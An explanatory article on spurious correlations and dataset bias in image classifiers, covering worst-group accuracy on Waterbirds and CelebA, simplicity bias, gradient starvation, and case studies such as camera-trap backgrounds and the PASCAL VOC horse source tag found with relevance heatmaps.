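# Spurious correlations and dataset bias in image classifiers: how to diagnose errors such as envelope called carton and bicycle called tricycle

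## What spurious correlations and dataset bias are

An image classifier is a program that picks, from a fixed list, the name of the object in a photograph. It can score well on a test by relying on a feature that usually appears with the object, such as the grass under a cow, and then make mistakes when that feature is missing. Researchers call the link between such a feature and the name a spurious correlation. Dataset bias is a broader term for any systematic difference between a collection of images and the world it is meant to represent.

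When a classifier calls an envelope a "carton" or a bicycle a "tricycle", looking at the photo rarely shows why. The classifier may have relied on something in the photo other than the object. The photo's label may be wrong and the classifier's answer correct. Or the fault may lie inside the network, in one of two places that need different repairs.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers go by the name of weights. All the layers except the last turn the pixels of an image x into a list of numbers h(x), the representation. In ResNet-50, a network that much of the research on this subject uses, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer turns the list into one score per class. For class k the score is

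sₖ = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

which is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant, and the classifier answers with the class that scores highest. An envelope therefore comes out as a carton whenever the carton score exceeds the envelope score. Either of two faults can bring that about. The representation may lack the information that separates envelopes from cartons, or it may contain that information while the last layer gives it too little weight.

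Training sets the weights from labelled examples. For each image xᵢ with label yᵢ, a loss function ℓ charges a penalty that grows as the score of the right class falls behind the others. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average penalty over all n images,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

as small as possible, where f(xᵢ) stands for the scores. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Nothing in the formula says which part of the picture the scores should depend on, and where an easy property lowers the average, training tends to settle on it.

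The examples often come from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. The full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023), but "ImageNet" usually means a subset with 1,000 classes, made for a yearly competition. This subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so published accuracies are usually measured on the validation images.

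### Core features, cues and shortcuts

A core feature is a visual property of the object itself, such as the three wheels of a tricycle. A cue is a visual property that often appears with the class but is not part of the object, such as a background, a second object, or a watermark. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the classifier.

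*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition in which each training image has a label y and an attribute a, and the association between them is spurious when a is "non-predictive" of y. In the training data the attribute does predict the label fairly well, which is why a classifier picks it up. "Non-predictive" must therefore mean that the attribute does not make the image a member of the class, so the association can fail to hold. A spurious association need not be accidental. Grazing cows stand on grass most of the time, and a fair sample of cow photographs would show this.

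A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training set but fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. At least three rules fit the training images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on images with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. The type of network also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every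 position, could not have taken this shortcut.

The training images did not show that shape was the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder", and Mucsányi and colleagues likewise hold that people define tasks and that data do not contain them. Which features are core and which are cues therefore depends on the task, so we have to say what a classifier is for before we can call its behaviour a shortcut. For example, a highway behind a car is a cue when the task is to sort photographs by vehicle, but if the task is to sort the same photographs by type of scene, the highway is the core feature and the car is the cue.

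People use context too. They react faster to objects in expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but their accuracy drops much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Relying on a contextual cue is not a fault in itself, because context is real evidence about what an image shows. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of dog breeds against computer-generated backgrounds, treats this reliance as a problem when the cue alone triggers a class although no such object is in the image. For example, a network may caption a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

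The criterion is too narrow for diagnosis, because a cue can do harm by overriding the object as well as by replacing it. For example, networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach even though the cow is in plain view, because the unusual background outweighs it. If a cue is to blame for the bicycle called a tricycle, that would be the same kind of error.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To measure that harm, researchers sort images by label and by the state of the cue. All images that share both form a group, and a group in which the cue points to the wrong class is a conflict group. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They took photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which includes a pixel-level outline of every bird, cut the birds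 out and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a database of scene photographs. Seabirds and waterfowl, from albatross to mallard, got the label "waterbird" and all other species the label "landbird". The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, the land scenes bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds went onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a way to find groups that nobody has labelled, lists the resulting counts:

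| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water (conflict) | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land (conflict) | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) correctly, but it would get every image in the two conflict groups wrong. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure because it is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each group.

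Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way until it fitted every training image. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The gap can be this large because the average gives small groups little weight. The test set has as many landbirds on water as on land, and likewise for waterbirds, but the researchers weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set to estimate average accuracy on data like the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier that got 40% of them wrong and made no other mistakes would still average 99.5%.

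Another run in the same paper gave results close to those of the pure background rule. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network averaged 93.8% accuracy on the test images but only 6.7% in its worst group.

The gap also appears in datasets that, unlike Waterbirds, were not built to contain a spurious correlation. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in these images, and its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group.

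Worst-group figures vary with the details of training, so comparisons are safest within one paper. *ExMap*, for example, reports 76.8% for an ordinarily trained network on Waterbirds, against the 60.0% above. Some of the measured errors also come from wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points to a known mistake in the dataset, which labels three landbird species "waterbird". When one of these birds appears in front of a forest, it counts as part of the smallest conflict group, and a classifier that correctly answers "landbird" is marked wrong.

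A more basic limit is that someone has to name the cue before comparing groups, and then find enough images of the rare groups. The Waterbirds validation and test sets could be balanced because the images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. A validation set split off at random from the training data would have held about a dozen images of waterbirds on land.

### Dataset bias

The bias in Waterbirds is deliberate, but most datasets have biases that nobody chose, which come from where the collectors looked for images and how they filtered them. In 2011 the researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a test for such biases called "Name That Dataset". If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, it should be hard to tell which one an image came from. They drew images from 12 datasets and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to identify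 the source of each image from simple descriptions of edges and layout. Its accuracy was well above chance. They also found that models did well on images from the dataset they were trained on and poorly on images from others.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger collections, which researchers had gathered partly to be more diverse. Their main test used YFCC (100 million images from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from a general web crawl). After training on a million images from each collection, a network identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three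 "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, and the network did no better than chance on new images from these. The real collections therefore differ in some way that carries over to images outside the training set.

(Dataset bias in this sense is a matter of coverage, and differs from social bias. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which would be mostly free of social bias and extremely unrepresentative of the world.)

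Liu and He suspected that the network had picked up technical traces such as compression, so they damaged the images to destroy those traces. Accuracy was still 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with strong noise, and 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) then found differences in content. YFCC leans towards outdoor and natural scenes with people, and DataComp towards digital graphics.

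Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute how much content matters. The collections differ in the original size of their images, which are usually all resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a small image leaves different marks in the pixels from shrinking a large one, so the resized images still carry a trace of their original size. To test whether networks use this trace, they generated textures with no content and gave them to networks trained to tell the three collections apart. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, one network assigned 808 to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size typical of CC, it assigned 510 to CC. Two other networks behaved similarly. This is good evidence that the dataset classifier had itself learned a shortcut, which a person looking at the resized images would be unlikely to suspect.

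It does not show that the trace accounts for most of the 84.7%, and the paper's other experiments are harder to interpret. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again, one network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%, but shrinking removes real detail along with the resizing marks. They also trained networks only on the difference between each image and a resized copy of it, and accuracy rose to 88.5%, but these difference images keep edges and fine print, which are also content.

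Their own measure of content avoids training on dataset names. They took representations from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, used an algorithm to sort the images into three clusters by similarity, and matched the clusters to the datasets in the way that gave the most correct matches, which was 47% of images. They also tested the method on original and artificially sharpened versions of the same pictures. Clustering separated the versions no better than chance, while a linear classifier fitted to the same representations told them apart 76.6% of the time, so the method does resist technical traces. But clustering finds only the broadest divisions in a set of images and would miss a difference in content that cuts across them. The 47% is therefore better read as a low estimate of the difference in content.

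The two later studies mostly agree on how the datasets differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou also find outdoor scenes in YFCC and commercial, object-centred pictures in DataComp, although they associate people mainly with CC. It is still unclear how much of the 84.7% comes from image content and how much from traces of resizing.

The older finding that networks do worse on datasets they weren't trained on has held up better. Liu and He trained a network without labels on each of six collections, then measured each network's loss on all six. On every collection, the network trained on it had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six had the lowest average loss.

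## How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

A network can come to rely on a cue for two reasons. The cue may carry real information about the labels in the training set, in which case any method that minimises the average loss will use it. Or the core feature alone may predict the labels better, but the network uses the cue because it is easier to learn. A better training procedure may remove the second kind of shortcut, but it cannot remove the first, which is the best solution for the training data.

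### When the cue lowers the training loss

Suppose a training set has two classes of equal size, and the cue matches the label in 95% of the images. The network identifies the core feature correctly in 90% of them, perhaps because the object is often small or blurred. Suppose also that, within each class, errors in identifying the core feature are equally common whether or not the cue matches the label.

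The best possible predictor weighs each piece of evidence by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, for the cue and ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.20, for the core feature. The predictor adds the two values when the cue and core feature point to the same class. When they point to different classes, it subtracts the smaller value from the larger and chooses the cue's class by a margin of about 0.75.

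| Cue | Reading of the core feature | Share of images | Log-odds for the true class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | +5.14 | right |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | +0.75 | right |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | −0.75 | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | −5.14 | wrong |

This predictor is right on 95% of all images but on none of the images in the conflict group. A predictor that used only the core feature would be right on 90% of the images in every group, so its overall accuracy would be lower. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, is also lower with the cue. It averages 0.33 for the core feature alone, 0.20 for the cue alone and 0.12 for both together. Ordinary training would therefore learn the shortcut even if it worked perfectly.

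If the network reads the core feature correctly 99% of the time, the feature's log-odds rise to 4.60. The classifier then follows the core feature whenever it disagrees with the cue, and accuracy is 99% both in the conflict group and overall. The switch from cue to core feature happens where the two are equally reliable, here at 95%. Since reliability varies between photographs, the same classifier may rely on the object when the view is clear and on the cue when the view is poor.

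The cue still has some effect in the 99% case. When the predictor reads the core feature correctly, it gives the true class a probability of 99.9% if the cue agrees and 84% if the cue conflicts. A cue can therefore change a classifier's confidence without causing an error.

If the core feature fully determines the label, the cue adds no information and the best predictor does not use it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call such problems perception tasks and include Waterbirds and the hair-colour task on CelebA, because the bird's body and the colour of the hair determine the label. Ordinary training still produced shortcuts on both. Information in the cue may be part of the reason, because an expert can label a bird from its body alone, but a network trained on 4,795 images recognises the body imperfectly.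 To separate the effect of this information from that of the training method, researchers have mostly used artificial data, where they know exactly how well each feature predicts the label.

### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple decision rules before complicated ones, and sometimes instead of them, which researchers call simplicity bias. For its experiments, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature.

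Each example in their artificial datasets was a list of 50 numbers. In one dataset, the first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. The classes alternated in five bands along each of the other numbers, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to identify the class. To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the first number, the simplest feature, reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the others at once did not affect performance, and even the networks' scores stayed essentially the same.

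The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. But when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks given the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the size of the network nor the amount of data had prevented them from learning the complex features before.

In one experiment, every picture in one class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and every picture in the other had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, relied on the digit alone, although GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

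In these experiments the simple feature predicted the label as well as the complex ones did, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In a further experiment, the researchers made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while the complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and fell to about 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. A search over the main training settings did not help. Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the simple feature alone allows, so the networks must have memorised many of the examples where it was uninformative.

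This is clear evidence that a network can rely on a worse feature when a perfect one is available. It is less certain how far this applies to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the cues in real datasets are simple. Two digits on black backgrounds are also much easier to tell apart than a car and a truck, and few real cues have such a large advantage.

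*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can also produce a gap between groups when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group may be more complex for the network than another. Low accuracy in one group therefore does not prove that there is a spurious correlation.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than the number of pieces in its boundary. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made artificial data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a cue that predicted it at most as often. They made the cue more available by multiplying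 its values, so that it varied over a wider range than the core feature.

Because the two features were correlated, even the best predictor would have used the cue to some extent. The researchers therefore measured how much more each network's answers depended on the cue than the best predictor's did. When both features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the cue was available enough, they favoured it even though it predicted the label less well. The bias grew as the researchers added layers, in tests where the cue was amplified 64 times and was right 85% of the time. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it.

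They then drew the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square in an image, and made one feature more available by enlarging its shape. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, tended to favour the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. This suggests one reason why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since a playground can fill most of a photograph while a tricycle's third wheel covers only a few pixels.

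An experiment with Waterbirds images supports that interpretation. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on these images.

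For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the same paper derives a rule for how predictivity and availability trade off. Let a be the factor that amplifies a feature, and let μ be the distance of each class average from the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations. Predictivity rises with μ. In a network that uses ReLU, a common nonlinear step, the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a cue that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the core feature. The derivation rests on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

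Availability may be hard to separate from predictivity in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which builds on the same theory of wide networks, varied a cue's correlation with the true label and found that the cue's measured availability rose with the correlation. When several shortcuts affect a label, the measure cannot detect one that the network learns later than another. This limits its use on Waterbirds, where most training images show landbirds and this imbalance acted as a shortcut of its own.

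### The preference for texture

From 2018 on, several groups reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, whereas people classify solid objects by shape. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's. Because the skin is part of the animal, a preference for texture can cause an error even when nothing around the object contributes to it. In principle, a network could misclassify a brown paper envelope as a carton for this reason.

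Later experiments made the preference for texture look less fixed. In work from 2022 that Hermann and colleagues describe, Tartaglini and others tested trained networks on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, which covered the whole image, including the background. As the researchers faded the background, the networks classified more and more by shape. So at least part of the preference came from how much of the image the texture covered, as in the experiment with the circle and the square.

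Training settings also affect which cues a network relies on. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs, and mapped which pixels influenced the predictions. Networks trained with a low rate depended more on backgrounds and on the object's colour and texture, while those trained with a high rate depended more on its outline. The researchers chose images that most high-rate networks got right and most low-rate networks got wrong, so the maps show extreme cases. Even so, a claim that networks prefer texture should specify the training settings and test images it applies to.

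### Cues first, core features later

Networks usually learn an easy cue before a harder core feature. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2024), Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most examples of each digit share a colour. Until the second pass through the training data, the output depended almost entirely on the colour. Sagawa and colleagues measured very low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after a single pass, which is consistent with the network learning the easy cue first.

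Yang and colleagues also worked out how fast each feature gains influence at the start of training in a two-layer network. The core feature's influence grows in proportion to its squared magnitude times the number of images in the class. The cue's influence grows in proportion to its own squared magnitude times a difference, the number of images in the class that show the cue minus the number in the other class that show it. With two classes of 1,000 images each and a cue that matches the label in 95% of them, the difference is 950 − 50 = 900, compared with 1,000 for the core feature. The cue therefore needs a squared magnitude only about 11% larger than the core feature's to gain influence faster.

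Slightly later in training, the ratio of a feature's variation across images to its magnitude also becomes important. If this ratio is much smaller for the cue than for the core feature, the output on most images comes to depend almost only on the cue. The proof covers cases in which the core feature is the better predictor.

Once the network has learned the cue, the core feature becomes harder to learn. Training uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, to change the weights. For the usual loss, each image contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. Before the network has learned anything, p and 1 − p are both 0.5 for every image.

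Suppose now that the network has learned a cue that matches the label in a share λ of the images, and that it gives the cue exactly the log-odds it deserves, ln(λ/(1 − λ)). Then 1 − p is 1 − λ on images where the cue is right and λ on images where it is wrong. The average over all images is

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ),

which is 4λ(1 − λ) times the original 0.5. For a cue that is right 95% of the time, the gradient that would teach the core feature shrinks to 19% of its former size. At 99% it shrinks to about 4%. Half of what remains comes from the few images that contradict the cue. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the factor 4λ(1 − λ) for a network in which one part has learned the cue and the rest has learned almost nothing. The general effect, in which a feature learned early deprives the others of gradient, has been known as gradient starvation since a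 2021 paper by Pezeshki and others.

A smaller gradient slows learning but doesn't necessarily stop it. Qiu and colleagues tested this on lists of +1s and −1s, where the core feature was the product of ten entries and the cue was the product of four, which is far easier to learn. The network received fresh examples throughout training. Simpler cues and stronger correlations delayed learning of the core feature, and the delay grew sharply once the correlation passed a threshold. Even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. But the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the cue was right 99% of the time. Shah and colleagues trained their networks on a fixed set of examples, and those networks never learned the core feature. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the fresh examples are a plausible reason for the different outcome, because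 a network cannot reduce its loss on new conflict examples by memorising old ones.

A network can also learn the cue and the core feature at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this with features that are built up in stages, where learning a simple part helps with the next one. This is a problem for repair methods that treat the mistakes of a briefly trained network as a list of conflict images, because those mistakes no longer single out the conflict images.

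A network can also retain the cue after learning the core feature. In the same experiments, different neurons came to represent the two features. When the correlation was strong, the cue neurons kept their weights, including those in the last layer, long after the network had learned the core feature. When the cue was right only about 60% of the time, those weights shrank. If such a network makes errors because of the cue, refitting the last layer may be enough to correct them.

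### Memorised conflict images

Gradient starvation explains why a core feature is learned late, but not why a network would still lack it after long training. Puli and colleagues studied this with a simple example. Each input had 300 numbers. The first was the cue, which matched the label 90% of the time and was multiplied by 10. The second was the label itself, a perfect core feature. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

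The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. By then the training loss was around one billionth, so the low test accuracy was not due to training getting stuck. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the cue indicated the correct class and about 30% where it indicated the wrong one.

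Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and training favours one that relies on the cue. When a linear model can separate the classes completely, training on the usual loss moves it towards the solution with the smallest weights that keeps every example at least a given distance, called the margin, from the boundary. Because the cue is ten times as large as the core feature, it achieves the same margin with a tenth of the weight. The cue gets roughly 100 training examples wrong, but each has its own pattern of noise, and with 298 noise values the model can memorise these patterns while hardly affecting the other examples. Using the cue and memorising the noise can therefore take less weight than using the core feature. New conflict examples have different noise, so the memorised patterns do not help the model classify them.

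Puli and colleagues prove that such a model relies more on the cue than on the core feature when conflict examples are few enough, the cue is large enough and there are enough noise values. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so the shortcut can arise without an oversized network, which many researchers had named as a cause. They also show that the existing account of gradient starvation does not fit this case, because its mathematical assumptions do not hold.

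This result seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found almost no bias in linear models. The noise probably explains the difference. Their inputs contained only the cue and the core feature, mixed together, so the models had nothing they could use to memorise exceptions. Photographs contain many details that could be used this way. For example, a network may recognise the few training photographs of waterbirds on land by a particular branch or shadow, without learning anything about waterbirds.

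Perfect accuracy on the training images is therefore no sign that the network has learned the core feature.

### Learning rate and model size

If training settings decide whether a network memorises the exceptions, then changing them should change how much the network relies on the shortcut. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. The best combination reached 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over two runs, but finding it required validation images with known groups. When they chose the settings by average accuracy over the classes instead, worst-group accuracy was 57.5%.

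Barsbey and colleagues trained networks at a range of learning rates until the networks classified every training image correctly. They then measured accuracy on test images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. The cue was the colour in Colored MNIST and the brighter digit in Double MNIST, which shows two digits side by side. Only 2.5% of the training images contradicted the cue. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates.

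| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% |

High rates generally gave better results until training became unstable. A Swin Transformer, a larger network of a different type, also improved on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

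The table also shows that the effect of model size depends on the learning rate. ResNet-50 has more layers than ResNet-18, and at its worst learning rate it relied on the cue much more, which fits the finding that depth strengthens the bias. At its best rate, it matched ResNet-18 on Double MNIST and trailed it by about five points on Colored MNIST. Comparing two networks at only one learning rate can therefore make an effect of the learning rate look like an effect of size.

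Barsbey and colleagues explain the benefit of high learning rates by the mistakes a network makes while it still follows the cue. High rates make the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident and its mistakes on conflict images produce a very large loss. In a two-class problem with 2.5% conflict images, for example, these images account for about 30% of the total loss when the class favoured by the cue scores 2 points above the other, and about 98% when it scores 6 points above. The next steps then mainly correct the mistakes on conflict images and weaken the parts of the network that rely on the cue. A low rate doesn't create this pressure, so the network can keep the cue and memorise the exceptions.

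Qiu and colleagues' derivation leads to a similar conclusion. A cue that is right 97.5% of the time corresponds to log-odds of 3.7. If the lead is below that value, the cue's influence can still grow, but if the lead is 6 points, the average gradient reduces it.

Barsbey and colleagues report that the networks in which conflict images had at some point made up the largest share of the loss were the most accurate on the unbiased test images. This correlation across training runs does not show that the large losses caused the higher accuracy.

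Puli and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, in which high learning rates and strong weight decay stop the margins from growing and so keep them similar on all images. In their CelebA runs, the settings that worked better did give similar losses on images that agreed with the cue and images that contradicted it. But on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found that the two losses were closer at low learning rates, so the reason a high learning rate helps is less well established than the benefit itself.

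## Documented cases and how they were found

Much of the evidence on how shortcuts arise comes from datasets that researchers built to contain one. We need ordinary datasets to learn whether classifiers also pick up cues that nobody planted, and the quality of the documentation for these cases varies a lot. In the best cases, someone changed the cue in an image without changing the object, and the prediction changed. In others, a classifier did badly on images from a new place, and researchers inferred the cue from what was different there.

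### Backgrounds: animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the problem with three photographs of cows and the labels that Clarifai, a commercial service, gave them. A cow in a pasture was labeled "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. The top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and the closest label for another beach picture was "mammal". The beach pictures differ from the pasture picture in more than the background, so the comparison doesn't establish that the background caused the failure.

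The measurements in the paper come from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background barely changes between images, and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 traps in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on images from ten of the traps. Then they tested it on images from the same ten traps taken on other days, and on images from nine other traps.

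| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The researchers kept to one region so that the species would stay the same, and the two test sets had a similar overall mix of species. A shortage of images per location doesn't explain the gap either. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations rose only from 80.6% with a quarter of the training images from each trap to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

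The experiment by Beery and colleagues is strong evidence that accuracy depends on location, but weaker evidence that the background is the reason, because they did not move any animal from one background to another. Cropping the images removed most of the background and shrank the gap in error between new and familiar locations from 22 percentage points to about 11. But the error at new locations rose from 2.2 to 2.4 times the error at familiar ones. The crops keep a little of the ground around the animal, and the camera traps also differ in lighting, viewing angle and type of flash. In one failure shown in the paper, the network mistook a bobcat in an unusual pose for a raccoon, an error that has little to do with the background.

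Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, both because the backgrounds are new and because some species were missing from the training data. A classifier will get a missing species wrong whether or not it relies on a shortcut, because the correct label is not on its list. Researchers still use the images from the Southwest to test classifiers across regions. *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a model meant to cope with changes of region, pairs them with camera-trap images from the African savanna.

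### Marks on the image: the horse and the source tag

The best-known case of a classifier using a mark in the image as a cue comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers that did well on it, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The latter is an older design that summarises small edge patterns statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

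To see which pixels a decision depended on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of a class and distributes it backwards through the classifier, layer by layer. Each unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the layer above and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. A unit thus receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. At the end every pixel has a value, the values add up to the score, and a heatmap shows where they are large.

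For some horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed the tags, since people rarely look through ten thousand images one by one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the classifier's horse score dropped markedly. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari that the classifier had recognised as a car, its answer changed to "horse". These edits show that the tag affects the decision. The size of the effect is less clear, because the main text gives examples from individual pictures but no error rates with and without the tag. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised many horses in some other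 way.

The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and its score hardly changed when the tag was removed. This result doesn't show that deep networks avoid shortcuts in general, because the two classifiers differed in their training data as well as their design. The deep network had already learned from other images, and the researchers then trained it on the 2012 edition of the collection instead of the 2007 edition. It also relied on a different shortcut.

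That shortcut came to light when the researchers stopped reading heatmaps one at a time. Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, works in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size.
3. Group them by similarity with spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show these groups to a person.

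For the horse class, the Fisher vector heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider. In two others, it relied on the tag, in upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. In the fourth, it relied on wooden hurdles and other things that surround horse riding. The clustering found the tag, which single heatmaps had already exposed, and pointed to the hurdles and other surroundings as a second cue.

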